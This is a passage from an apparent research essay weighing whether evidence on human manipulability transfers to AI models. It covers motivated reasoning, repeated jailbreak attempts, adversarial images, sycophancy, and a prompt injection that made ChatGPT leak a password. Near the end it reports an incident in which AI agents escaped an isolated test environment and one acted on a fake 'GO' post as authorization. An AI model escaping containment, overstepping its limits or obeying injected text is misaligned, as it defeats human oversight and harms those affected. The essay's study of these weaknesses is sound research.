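A result close to zero is informative only if it is precise. The paper reports an interval of −0.04 to 0.0043 for the interaction, but the upper limit is probably a misprint for 0.043, since such intervals are normally symmetric around the estimate. Kahan's 20-point effect was between people about 1.9 standard deviations apart in numeracy, or roughly 10 points per standard deviation. If Stagnaro and colleagues also measured numeracy in standard deviations, as is usual, their data rule out an average effect of more than about 4 points per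 standard deviation, which excludes Kahan's estimate but not a small effect.

On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was reversed. People below the median in numeracy were 19.2 points more accurate when the answer suited their views, compared with 1.9 points for people above the median. This could easily be chance, since each topic had only about 470 people and the interaction was not statistically significant (P = 0.089). Only taxation resembled the original result, and that interaction was not significant either (P = 0.069).

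Kahan's team may have overestimated the effect. When an effect is small and the data are noisy, the studies that reach statistical significance tend to be those that overestimated it. Americans might instead have changed between 2013, when Kahan's team collected its data, and 2022, when Stagnaro's did, but overestimation is a simpler explanation.

### True and false headlines

News headlines are closer than a table to what a propagandist would use, but unlike a table, they don't contain everything needed to find the right answer. In a typical experiment, participants read real and fabricated headlines and say whether each is true. Counting only the false headlines people believe can mislead, because someone who believes almost everything will do badly on false headlines and very well on true ones.

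Signal detection theory separates *discrimination*, which is how well a person tells true headlines from false ones, from *response bias*, which is a general tendency to answer "true" or "false". Suppose Ana answers "true" to 80% of true headlines and 20% of false ones, while Ben answers "true" to 95% of true headlines and 48% of false ones. The usual measure of discrimination is z(H) − z(F), where H and F are the shares of true and false headlines that a person calls true, and z converts a proportion into a distance along a bell curve. Ana's score is 0.84 − (−0.84), or about 1.7. Ben's is 1.64 − (−0.05), which is also about 1.7. They are equally good at telling true from false, but Ben is much more inclined to answer "true", so he believes more than twice as many false headlines.

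Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, applied this method to the raw data from 31 American experiments, with 11,561 participants and 256,337 judgements. They measured analytical thinking with the cognitive reflection test. Their model produced these estimates, with 95% credible intervals:

| Effect | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical thinking on discrimination | 0.66 | 0.52 to 0.81 |
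| Analytical thinking on the tendency to answer "true" | −0.19 | −0.26 to −0.12 |
| Congenial content on the tendency to answer "true" | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.37 |
| Extra tilt towards congenial content with more analytical thinking | 0.16 | 0.09 to 0.24 |

Sultan and colleagues found that analytical thinkers were much better at telling true from false news and more sceptical in general, but also more biased towards headlines that suited their politics. This bias is evidence for amplification, from more than ten times as many people as in Kahan's experiment. Sultan and colleagues urge caution because the effect is modest, and note that studies with large, representative samples had failed to find it.

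The practical meaning of the extra tilt is clearer when it is set against the other effects. In this kind of model, better discrimination raises the tendency to call a true headline true by half the estimate (0.33) and lowers it by the same amount for a false headline. General scepticism lowers it by 0.19 for both. For a headline one unit more congenial than average on the model's scale, the tilt adds back 0.16, and for one that is equally uncongenial it takes away another 0.16. Adding these up gives a rough picture of what happens as analytical thinking rises by one unit:

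| Headline | Change in tendency to call it true | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True, congenial | +0.30 | Better |
| True, uncongenial | −0.02 | About the same |
| False, congenial | −0.36 | Better |
| False, uncongenial | −0.68 | Better |

Analytical thinkers seem less likely than other people to believe a fabricated headline, even one that flatters their side, but they are about as likely to reject a true headline that goes against their side. An adversary would probably find it harder to make them believe a falsehood than to make other people believe it, but may find it no harder to make them dismiss an unwelcome true report.

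Formal education didn't provide the same protection. More educated participants were not clearly better at telling true from false (0.07, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.13), and were slightly more inclined to answer "true". So the benefit of analytical thinking may not extend to every trait people associate with being clever.

### Relying on what one already believes

In 2021, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand offered another explanation for such results. More able people may rely more on their prior beliefs about a topic, rather than on party loyalty. Because Democrats and Republicans start with different beliefs, this would look like political bias that grows with ability.

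Relying on prior beliefs can be reasonable. Suppose a report is twice as likely to appear if a gun law works as if it doesn't, and two readers start out 80% and 20% confident that the law works. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, they should end up at 89% and 33%. Both have moved in the same direction by the right amount, and they still disagree. Similarly, a reader who knows a lot about a politician is right to be suspicious of a headline that doesn't fit what they know. If analytical thinkers know more about politics, some of the extra tilt that Sultan and colleagues found may come from using that knowledge sensibly.

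This defence works less well for the tables, because participants had to say what a fictional study showed, which doesn't depend on whether gun control works in reality. But prior beliefs could still affect how carefully people check. An accountant who gets a surprising total adds the column again, and may let an expected total pass. This is a sensible way to use limited effort, and it would produce the pattern Kahan's team reported even if participants had no wish to please a political group. There is a hint of this in the original data. The statistical model estimated that a participant with average politics and average numeracy was about 26 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when the table showed that the ban increased crime than when it showed a decrease. Kahan and colleagues suggest that many people on both sides expected the ban not to work.

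Stagnaro and colleagues tested the idea directly by accounting for participants' prior beliefs about the topic. The advantage for politically congenial answers shrank only from 9.3 points to 8.1. Agreement with prior beliefs had a separate effect of about 6 points, which was no larger among more numerate people (P = 0.80). These results count against the claim that numerate people rely more on prior beliefs, at least when reading tables. The remaining 8.1 points may still partly reflect beliefs that the study's questions didn't capture.

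Yu and Opfer reached a different conclusion with 1,000 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They found no motivated numeracy when they grouped participants by politics, but they did find it in an unplanned analysis that grouped participants by their prior attitudes to the question. The pattern also appeared on a question about skin cream, where political loyalty can hardly be the cause.

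There are reasons to doubt this result. In their sample, more numerate people did worse whenever the right answer was that the cream or the ban had reduced the problem, and better whenever the right answer was an increase. Skill at reading tables can't explain that pattern. Careless participants, who would also score badly on numeracy, may have tended to pick the first option, which was "decrease" in the gun-control question. Average accuracy was 49.9%, about what guessing would produce.

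Relying on prior beliefs, even when it is reasonable, makes a person harder to mislead with a single false message, but also harder to correct once a manipulator has gradually convinced them of something false.

### How well each claim holds up

It is well established that people are biased towards congenial conclusions. The bias appeared in Kahan's American sample, in Connor's European one, across the topics that Stagnaro's team pooled, and in the headline experiments. It is less certain that this is motivated reasoning, because researchers have only partly separated what people want to be true from what they already believe. In the best sample, the effect on how people read a table was about 9 points. That is large enough to matter, though most people would have given the same answer whether or not the conclusion was congenial.

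There is also good evidence that skill doesn't remove the bias. In Stagnaro's study, numeracy raised accuracy but didn't change the average bias, and Connor's team found no sign of a smaller bias either. The main exception is Stagnaro's gun-control result, where the bias almost disappeared among more numerate people, but that result rests on a small part of the sample.

The evidence that reasoning skill amplifies the bias is weak. For tables, the large effect in the original experiment is probably wrong, and any true average effect is likely to be small. For headlines, the pooled data suggest a small amplification, which may partly reflect knowledge. This evidence supports only a modest version of the premise that ability "sometimes" helps people rationalize. It gives little reason to expect cleverer people to be easier to fool overall, since they made fewer mistakes in most of these studies.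 Kahan and colleagues also stress that very few factual questions become signs of group loyalty. For example, Americans aren't politically divided over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections. A typical fraud doesn't concern a partisan issue either.

### Showing people the right comparison

Ballarini and Sloman's experiment is more useful for judging whether warnings and hints help able people most. Everyone did the same kinds of task, but a random half got help. Before answering, that half saw several interpretations of the data, including both shortcuts and the correct comparison, and chose the one that best explained the numbers.

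Among highly numerate students, accuracy was 68% with a menu of interpretations and 43% without one. The accuracy gap between congenial and uncongenial problems was 3 points with the menu and 25 without it. If these students had been using their skill to defend their side, the menu should have made it easier to pick a convenient interpretation, but they mostly picked the right one. Less numerate students did worse with the menu, at 13% compared with 28%. Their gap was also smaller, at 11 points compared with 26, but they got so few answers right that there wasn't much room for a gap.

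The main analysis included 55 students, so these figures are very uncertain. About a third of the highly numerate students who got help suspected what the study was about, and may have tried harder to look impartial. Still, the result fits the idea that targeted defences work better for more capable people.

Yu and Opfer tried a different kind of help, drawing the same numbers as two lines of equal length, each divided between good and bad outcomes, so that people could see the proportions without calculating. Accuracy was 56% with the lines and 43% with the table. The lines helped whether or not the data suited people's politics, and the benefit did not clearly depend on numeracy. A defence may therefore favour able people less when it takes less understanding to use.

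## Can averages from human studies tell us about the worst case?

Stagnaro's team showed people tables from a small set and reported how often they misread them. In most studies of human error, researchers likewise fix the materials, show them to many people and average the results. Someone trying to trick an employee or an AI model into giving up a password, by contrast, has a particular target, can drop whatever doesn't work, and needs to succeed only once.

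### Average case and worst case

Let p(x, t) be the probability that a target t, which could be a person or a model, fails when it receives the input x, such as an email or an image. *Average-case susceptibility* is how often typical attempts mislead typical targets:

average case = E[p(x, t)]

Here E is the average over inputs drawn from the researchers' materials and targets drawn from the population. *Worst-case robustness* concerns whether any input an adversary can find makes the target fail. For a single target, it depends on the most damaging input:

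worst case for t = max p(x, t), over every x in X

A worst-case figure means little unless we know what is in X, the set of inputs the attacker can reach. Researchers who attack image classifiers usually limit how much each pixel can change, because otherwise they could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.

For the same set of inputs, the worst-case failure rate is at least as high as the average, and it can be far higher. Suppose each of ten scam emails reliably fools a different tenth of the population. If a study sends each person one of these emails at random, about 10% of people will fall for it. Sending everyone the same email would also fool 10%, whichever email was used. But a scammer who knew which email worked on which person could fool everyone.

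Attackers rarely have time to find the true worst case, so security in practice depends on the chance that an attacker succeeds within a certain number of tries. This measure falls between the average and the worst case.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each try succeeds with probability p, regardless of earlier tries, then all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 90% chance of at least one success, an attacker needs n = ln 0.1 / ln(1 − p) tries, which is roughly 2.3/p when p is small. That is about 26 tries at p = 8.5% and about 460 at p = 0.5%, two success rates from a public competition in attacking AI models.

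| Tries | Chance of success at p = 8.5% | Chance of success at p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 59% | 5% |
| 26 | 90% | 12% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 39% |
| 460 | over 99.9% | 90% |

A system with the lower rate is 17 times as safe on a single try. This difference matters a great deal if the attacker gets only ten tries, perhaps because someone notices and blocks them, but much less if the attacker can automate the attempts, since a few hundred tries may then take little effort. An attacker who finds an input that works reliably can also reuse it without searching again.

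The same arithmetic applies to organizations. Binance blocked 57 attacks, but a success rate of only 1.2% per attack would give attackers a 50% chance of getting through at least once in 58 tries.

The formula assumes that tries are independent and have the same chance of success, which is often false. One problem is that p differs between targets. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked the formula against data from repeated attempts to jailbreak leading models, using 159 harmful requests. It worked well for each individual request. But for most models, the success rate averaged over all the requests rose much more slowly, because some requests had a tiny chance of success on each try and held the average down. The exception was a small Llama model, which the attackers had jailbroken on every request within the allowed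 number of tries.

Differences between targets can greatly change how often repeated tries succeed. Suppose half of all targets fail on 16.5% of tries and the other half on 0.5%. The average is 8.5%, but 26 tries per target will succeed against only about 56% of targets, rather than the 90% expected if every target failed at the average rate. Reaching 90% takes about 320 tries per target.

Targets can also learn. Someone who spots one fake invoice will probably look harder at the next and may warn colleagues, so later tries are less likely to work. Repeating a trick the target already recognizes adds almost nothing. But attackers also learn from their failures, and one who improves will need fewer tries than the formula suggests. So 26 and 460 show how slowly safety improves against a persistent attacker, but they aren't forecasts.

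### Searching for weaknesses in human choices

A few experiments search for inputs that exploit people. Searching directly on people is slow because an automated attacker may need hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. Researchers therefore usually fit a model to people's behaviour, train the attacker against that model, and then test the resulting attack on people.

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, did this for three simple tasks. In one, people repeatedly chose between two squares and won a cent whenever their choice held a reward. The researchers fitted a neural network to the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. They then used reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) to produce a program that placed the rewards so that the network would choose one square, the target, more often. The program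 had to put exactly 25 rewards behind each square, so it couldn't just put more behind the target.

When 157 new participants played against the program, they chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The program had to assign rewards to the other square too, but it mostly did so at moments when the person was unlikely to choose that square.

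The attacks worked less well on targets they weren't designed for. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a program against a simple learning algorithm. In simulations, each program got its own target to pick the intended square on about 73% to 76% of trials. When the researchers swapped the targets, the program built for people succeeded on 55% of trials against the algorithm, and the program built for the algorithm succeeded on 58% against the model of people. Resisting an attack designed for a different target is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

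The effect was smaller in a test of self-control, in which people pressed a key when they saw a common shape and held back when they saw a rare one. The program could only choose where in the sequence the rare shapes appeared, and it couldn't see how anyone was responding. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average over 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third task was closer to a con. In each of ten rounds, a person decided how much of 20 units of money to give a partner. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the partner chose how much to return. A program trained to earn as much as possible as the partner repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more from 209 people than a partner who repaid at random. Another version, trained to even out the earnings, narrowed the gap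 between the players, so the same method can also steer people towards fair outcomes.

An attacker may not need a mathematical model of the target. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) launched a competition to find out whether psychological principles or quantitative models were better at biasing choices, using the task with two options and 25 rewards behind each. The winning entry, described in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025), relied on a psychological hunch that people like regularity. It rewarded the target option in a simple pattern that kept developing as long as the person chose that option, and stopped the pattern when they tried the other one.

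People facing this algorithm chose the target 69.8% of the time, almost the same as against Dezfouli's trained program. The standardized effect was large (Cohen's d = 1.16, an average shift of 1.16 standard deviations). Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of "nudges", subtle changes to how people encounter a choice, which put the average effect at only 0.04 after correcting for unpublished failures. The comparison is unfair because nudges aim at decisions such as organ donation, while the game was played for cents. Still, it shows how poorly the average effect of a kind of intervention can predict the effect of its best example. The result wasn't just luck, since two nearly identical versions produced biases of 70.4% and 69.2% in separate groups.

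An attack can also work through advice. *Learning to Lie* (2025) describes an AI assistant that helped human teams honestly for ten rounds, then tried to damage their decisions for fifteen. When a machine-learning model guided the attack, the scores of 13 teams fell significantly below what the honest rounds predicted (p < 0.01). When a hand-built theory of how people trust guided it, the damage to 12 teams was smaller and could have been chance (p = 0.12). With so few teams, the size of either effect is uncertain.

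### Images that mislead machines and people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested people more directly with the tiny image changes that fool classifiers. They blurred images roughly as the eye does and looked for changes that would fool ten neural networks at once, hoping these would also work on people. Each of 38 participants saw an image for 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

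People made more mistakes on these images than on images with the same changes turned upside down. The flipped changes served as a control because they added the same amount of clutter but hardly affected the networks. In another condition, participants had to choose between two wrong labels, such as "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They picked the targeted label more often than chance. But the images generally didn't fool people who could look for as long as they liked. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that people may be more robust when they have time, or that they may have other weaknesses that attacks designed on these networks don't exploit.

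*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an increase in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points, in an experiment that seems to use the same 38 participants. The researchers then removed the time limit and recruited nearly 400 people for each of several new experiments. In one, they made two almost identical versions of a picture, altering one towards, say, "cat" and the other towards a different category. Participants said which version looked more like a cat, even though the picture showed something else.

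When no pixel value changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255, people's choices agreed with the alteration 52% of the time. A neural network not used to design the changes agreed 85.3% of the time. Larger changes affected people more, but even with changes of up to 16 levels, people who were shown one altered image and asked what it showed seldom mislabelled it.

Some of the apparent agreement between people and machines depends on how researchers ask. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often work out what label a machine had given a strange image, which is different from being fooled by it. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argued that participants were making educated guesses from features such as colour. Agreement fell to near chance when the researchers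 controlled for the choice of images and answer options. This objection is less damaging to Veerabadran's experiment, where the same pair of images drew different answers depending on which category the researchers asked about. But it is a good reason not to assume that people believe the answers they are forced to choose.

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reported a much larger effect. The researchers designed their image changes on adversarially trained networks, which seem to rely on features closer to those people use. In tests on 119 people, each image appeared for a fifth of a second and viewers chose among nine kinds of animal. With the largest changes in the main range, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong answer, people gave it 60% of the time,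 against 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

Changes of the same overall size designed on an ordinary network had almost no effect. If Gaziv and colleagues had tested only those, they would have concluded that people were robust. The successful attack did not depend on unusually big changes. Its changes came to about 8% of the brightness range per pixel value (as a root mean square), while Elsayed's team allowed up to 12.5%.

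It is less clear that the viewers were wrong. If most people call an altered picture of a dog a cat, perhaps it has become a picture of a cat. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this problem by checking that people with unlimited time still saw the original object. If an alteration still changes people's answers when they look for longer, we may have no better way to judge what the picture shows than by those answers.

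These experiments can miss weaknesses because the models used to guide them predict people imperfectly. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, made 1,008 images on which pairs of adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed, and showed them to 60 people. On images where it was one of the disagreeing pair, each classifier predicted people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority choice of other participants predicted them about 85% to 87% of the time. An attacker who relies on such a classifier will sometimes pursue weaknesses that people don't have and miss ones they do have.

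Fitting the model to one person may make an attack more effective. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, collected about 500 judgements of ambiguous handwritten digits from each of 18 people, tuned a network to each person, and generated digits meant to make two particular people disagree. These digits split a pair between the two intended readings only about 3 percentage points more often than digits from a general set. When a digit did split a pair, each person gave the answer intended for them about 12 points more often. So some weaknesses are personal, as in the example of the ten emails, but this attack exploited them only slightly.

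### A small shift is not a reliable exploit

Veerabadran's 52% is very unlikely to be due to chance, but an effect that small would be almost useless for making a particular person do a particular thing. Participants had to choose one of two images, so about 50% of answers would have gone the attacker's way anyway. Putting 52% into the formula for repeated attempts would wrongly suggest that two or three tries are enough. The formula needs the probability of a harmful action that the target wouldn't otherwise have taken, which forced choices between two pictures of an omelette don't measure.

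Small shifts can matter to someone who wants to influence a crowd. If a million undecided people each made one choice, a shift of two percentage points would change about 20,000 choices. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a researcher on Veerabadran's team, worries in his talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans* that an AI able to generate video, audio and text tailored to one person, using their online history, could control what they buy or what outrages them. His image results make it more plausible that such stimuli exist, but they don't show that anyone can find them or how strong they would be.

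The 70% in the choice game is a much bigger shift, but it also falls short of an exploit in the security sense. It describes a tendency over 100 decisions with almost nothing at stake, and nobody gave up a password or their savings. People did lose some rewards by it. In the competition, participants who split their choices fairly evenly found 28 rewards on average, while the rest found 24.6. Gaziv's images come closest to a reliable attack, but they changed what people saw at a glance, which falls far short of changing what people do after thinking about it.

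### Which way the mismatch cuts

Averages from human studies probably understate how vulnerable people, including intelligent people, are to a determined attacker. Even if intelligence halves the number of ordinary scams someone falls for, a patient scammer may only need to try about twice as many times.

Whether ability helps against the hardest attacks is a separate question, and the averages say very little about it. These invented figures show three possibilities for how often attacks succeed against less able and more able people:

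| What ability does | Ordinary attempts: less able, more able | Best available attack: less able, more able |
|---|---|---|
| Protects only against hard attacks | 10%, 10% | 90%, 20% |
| Protects only against ordinary attempts | 20%, 2% | 90%, 90% |
| Opens a weakness to hard attacks | 10%, 10% | 40%, 90% |

In the top and bottom rows, a study of ordinary attempts would find no relationship between ability and resistance, although ability has opposite effects on the worst case in those two rows. In the middle row, the study would find that ability protects strongly, but this protection disappears against a good attacker. So the near-zero correlation between intelligence and myside bias doesn't show that the best manipulation works equally well on everyone, and the fairly strong correlation between intelligence and rational thinking doesn't show that clever people can withstand it.

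The experiments that search for weaknesses don't settle this, because Dezfouli's, Veerabadran's and Gaziv's teams didn't measure general ability. The choice competition offers one hint. The winning algorithm adapted to each person's choices, yet it pulled some participants almost entirely to one side and hardly moved others. Nobody knows whether this difference in resistance is related to intelligence, or whether a different attack would have worked on those who resisted.

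To find out, researchers would have to test each participant's ability, search for attacks on each one with the same budget, and count the tries until one worked. This would be expensive with people, and each failed attempt might put the participant on guard. It is much easier with a language model, which can start every attempt with no memory of the last.

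## Where does the comparison between people and AI systems fail?

The argument from people to AI works only if whatever makes clever people exploitable also operates in capable models. The two differ in ways that matter to an attacker. For example, a language model may forget every failed attack, while a person can remember them. Some differences suggest that the argument overestimates how exploitable capable AI is, and others suggest that it underestimates this. Researchers could test most of them.

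### People cover a narrow range of ability

Human studies compare members of one species, whose adult brains seldom differ in size by more than a factor of two. Some language models have hundreds of times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) as others. The strength of a correlation depends on how much the members of a sample differ, so a correlation found among people may be stronger or weaker among models.

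Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016) use university admissions to explain the problem in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*. A medical school that selects students by an entrance test only learns how the admitted applicants do later, and all of them scored well. Among these students, the test can look like a poor predictor even if it would predict well across all applicants. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017) simulated 1,000 applicants in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*. The test correlated .57 with later success among all applicants but only .37 among the fifth who were admitted. A little of the drop came from the admissions rule, which let good school grades make up for a poor test result, and the rest came from the narrower range of scores.

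The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Suppose ability x predicts resistance to manipulation y with correlation r in a full population, and both have a standard deviation of 1. Then y = rx + noise, and the noise has variance 1 − r². Now take a narrower sample, in which the spread of ability is only a fraction u of the full spread. Ability accounts for a variance of r²u² there, while the noise is as large as before, so the correlation becomes:

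r' = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

With r = 0.6 and u = 0.3, this gives 0.18 / 0.82, or about 0.22. A point of ability adds as much resistance in the narrow sample as in the full population, but the effect is harder to see among the noise.

Solving the formula for r gives a standard correction, which testing programmes use to estimate how well an admissions test would predict success among all applicants. Applied to the human findings, it shows what the same relationship would look like across a wider range of ability:

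| Correlation among people | If the range were 3 times as wide | If it were 10 times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

A correlation of 0.05 is very hard to tell from zero, because a study would need about 3,100 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it. So a relationship that psychologists would reasonably report as absent could be substantial across models, which span a wider range of capability than people do. If the true correlation is zero, however, a wider range would not change it.

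The correction assumes that the relationship is linear, with equal scatter throughout, and nobody knows whether either assumption holds beyond the human range. The columns for 3 and 10 times are illustrations, because nobody has put people and models on a common scale of ability. A model with ten times the parameters does not have ten times the ability. Still, range restriction weakens the strong version of the first premise, that ability makes no difference to how often people are fooled.

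Studies of admitted students can miss a relationship because the students differ little in ability, and comparisons of leading models have the same problem. In *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), six leading models did three types of task, such as choosing the best deal from online listings that included a real scam, with and without bad advice from another model. Across the 18 combinations of model and task type, success without advice correlated only .28 with success under bad advice (p = .25). The paper concludes that performance and vigilance are largely separate. But the models' average scores without advice ran only from 67% to 74%, and 18 data points are consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.66. To test whether the narrow range hides a relationship, researchers could attack models from the whole range of capability, all with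 the same defences, and check whether any relationship fades when they keep only the top few.

### Differences between people and changes within one

Even a strong correlation across people wouldn't show what happens when one person, or one model, becomes more able. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) shows that a relationship across people can have the opposite sign from the relationship within one person. People who work faster on mental tasks also tend to be more accurate, but each person makes more mistakes when they hurry. Similarly, children with higher IQs drink more alcohol as adults, but drinking more doesn't raise a person's IQ.

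Full reversals are probably uncommon. Kievit and colleagues cite a simulation in which they appeared in under 2% of random tables. More likely, the relationship across people has the right sign but the wrong size. More able people tend to have more schooling and may more often have jobs that provide security training, which would make ability look more protective than it is. They may also have more money and attract more skilled scammers, which would hide some of the protection ability gives. This difference doesn't favor either conclusion, but it is a reason for anyone to give the human correlations less weight.

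It is nearly impossible to run an experiment that raises people's general ability and leaves everything else unchanged. An AI developer can run one on models, though it is expensive, by training the same design on the same data at several sizes, giving each model the same safety training, and attacking them all. Comparing released models is a poor substitute because the developers that can afford to train the most capable ones can probably also afford the most safety testing, which would make capability look more protective than it is.

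### Vigilance evolved along with communication

It may also be wrong to start by assuming that people are gullible. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) ask why people listen to each other at all. Listeners gain a great deal from what others know, but speakers' interests rarely match theirs exactly, and a speaker will often do better by misleading them. If listeners believed everything, deception could wipe out the benefit of listening. Since people everywhere rely on what others tell them, Sperber and colleagues infer that people calibrate their trust well enough to benefit from listening. On this theory, the ability to communicate and the checks on it, which the researchers call *epistemic vigilance*, "must have evolved together".

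"Epistemic Vigilance" compares vigilance towards what others say to walking down a crowded street. People walk without fear of collision while loosely monitoring everyone's path, and they pay more attention when someone lurches towards them. In the same way, listeners can be vigilant and still trust most people most of the time. They check whether the source is competent and well-meaning, and whether the content fits with what they already know. Both checks depend on being able to understand a message without accepting it. Children of two often contradict statements they think are false, and by four they can predict that a dishonest informant will say something untrue.

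Some psychologists think that people believe a statement first and doubt it afterwards. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, people read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, and then saw the word "true" or "false". When something distracted them from the word "false", they tended to remember the statement as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna is. They cite a later experiment in which the automatic acceptance disappeared for statements whose falsehood would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father".

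Even trained observers struggle to spot lies from a speaker's behaviour, including lies told by three-year-olds. According to the theory, people are protected more by considering what a speaker stands to gain, and by the damage that lying does to a speaker's reputation. *In Trust We Trust*, a philosophical paper, likewise says that people overrate how well they detect deception but become more guarded when the stakes are high or the speaker may have a reason to deceive.

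Hugo Mercier, who helped develop the theory, has since gone further, arguing that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. The best evidence comes from news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, pooled 303 results from 194,438 people in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news (by 1.12 standard deviations), and their mistakes leaned towards doubting true stories (0.32). But researchers had taken the false headlines from those fact-checkers had already caught, and nobody had searched for headlines that would fool these particular people. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's case accepts that people who respond to small social cues aren't necessarily gullible, but objects that such responses still give manipulators a way to influence them.

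If Sperber and colleagues are right, another possible reason for the weak link between intelligence and some kinds of susceptibility is that everyone inherits a good deal of protection, to which differences in intelligence add little. In the notation A(c, d), where c is capability and d is targeted defence, no normal adult has a d of zero, so psychologists have never observed A(c, 0) in people. Human studies therefore can't isolate ability without targeted defences, which the first premise is about.

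### Instructions and data in one stream

Language models have no comparable history. They first learn to predict text, and a model can predict a con artist's next sentence without being disposed to distrust him. Developers then train it to follow instructions. The developer's rules, the user's request and any web page the model fetches reach it as a single sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, but the model has to learn to give the parts different authority. A person who opens a letter knows without effort that its writer isn't their boss. Rehberger exploited this weakness in an attack on ChatGPT, using instructions on a web page to make it leak a password.

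A model may be more capable than a person but less vigilant, in which case human evidence would underestimate how exploitable capable models are. Capability could still help if it makes a model better at working out who wrote each part of its input. One test would take models with equal training on distinguishing users' messages from fetched documents, and place the same instruction in each. If capability helps, the gap between how often a model obeys the user and how often it obeys the document should be wider in more capable models.

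Robinson and colleagues found a gap between models' ability to judge advice and their ability to resist it. When asked to rate the recommended action from −1 to 1, the models gave malicious advice an average of −0.47 and helpful advice +0.54. Yet malicious advice cut their success rate from about 71% to about 31%. The models could apparently tell that the advice was bad but followed it anyway when they weren't asked to rate it. However, the ratings came from a modified version of the experiment, and asking for them may have prompted some scrutiny, much as a warning does for people.

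The researchers then built a defence on this result. One query extracts the adviser's recommended action, another rates that action without seeing the adviser's argument, and a third chooses an action with no advice at all. A formula then weighs the adviser's apparent usefulness against the model's own skill. Success under malicious advice rose to about 67%, but success under helpful advice fell from 91% to about 74%. Both new rates are close to the 71% that the models managed alone, so the defence seems to work mostly by ignoring the adviser. If the theory is right, human vigilance does better because it lets good advice through.

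AI systems can fail to check a source in ways that look very human. Robinson and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and coordinated through an improvised message board. One agent had reasoned that it shouldn't harm real outside systems. Then another posted "GO" with a made-up six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and went ahead. Many employees have made a similar mistake by paying a fake invoice after an urgent message from someone posing as their manager.

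### Agreeableness in place of loyalty

The premise about rationalization transfers less well. Kahan's team explained political bias by people's need to stay on good terms with their group, and a language model has no such relationships to protect. It might still reproduce partisan habits from its training text, particularly if told to play a partisan. Researchers could test this by giving models the gun-control table with the headings both ways round, with and without a political role, to see whether the gap in accuracy grows with capability.

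Models often show *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their answers, which can reward agreement. Robinson and colleagues suggest that this could also explain why their models trusted the adviser, but they didn't test it. Sycophancy is almost the opposite of motivated reasoning, because a sycophantic model gives up its conclusion where a partisan would cling to one. A manipulator therefore has to find out what a partisan already wants to believe, but may only need to state a conclusion for a sycophantic model to adopt it.

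Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, measured this in seven models. For each model, they collected questions it consistently got right and questions it consistently got wrong. A simulated user then disagreed with the model, pushing towards a wrong answer when the model had been right and towards the right answer when it had been wrong. A model that simply gives in will look good on the questions it got wrong, so they used the signal detection measure of discrimination, z(H) − z(F), where H is how often the model gives in when the user is right and F is how often it gives in when the user is wrong.

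| Models | Gave up a correct answer | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro | At most 25% of conversations | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Ministral 3 (3, 8 and 14 billion parameters) | 53% to 81% | Below 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% to 97% | Below 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 96% to 100% | Too close to the ceiling to measure |

The ranges cover different kinds of pressure. Forceful wording added little, and it made the GPT-6 models less likely to give in. Citing a textbook that the model couldn't look up made five of the seven models more likely to give in. It also made DeepSeek and all three Ministral models worse at telling correction from manipulation. The citation should have helped them do this, because the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong.

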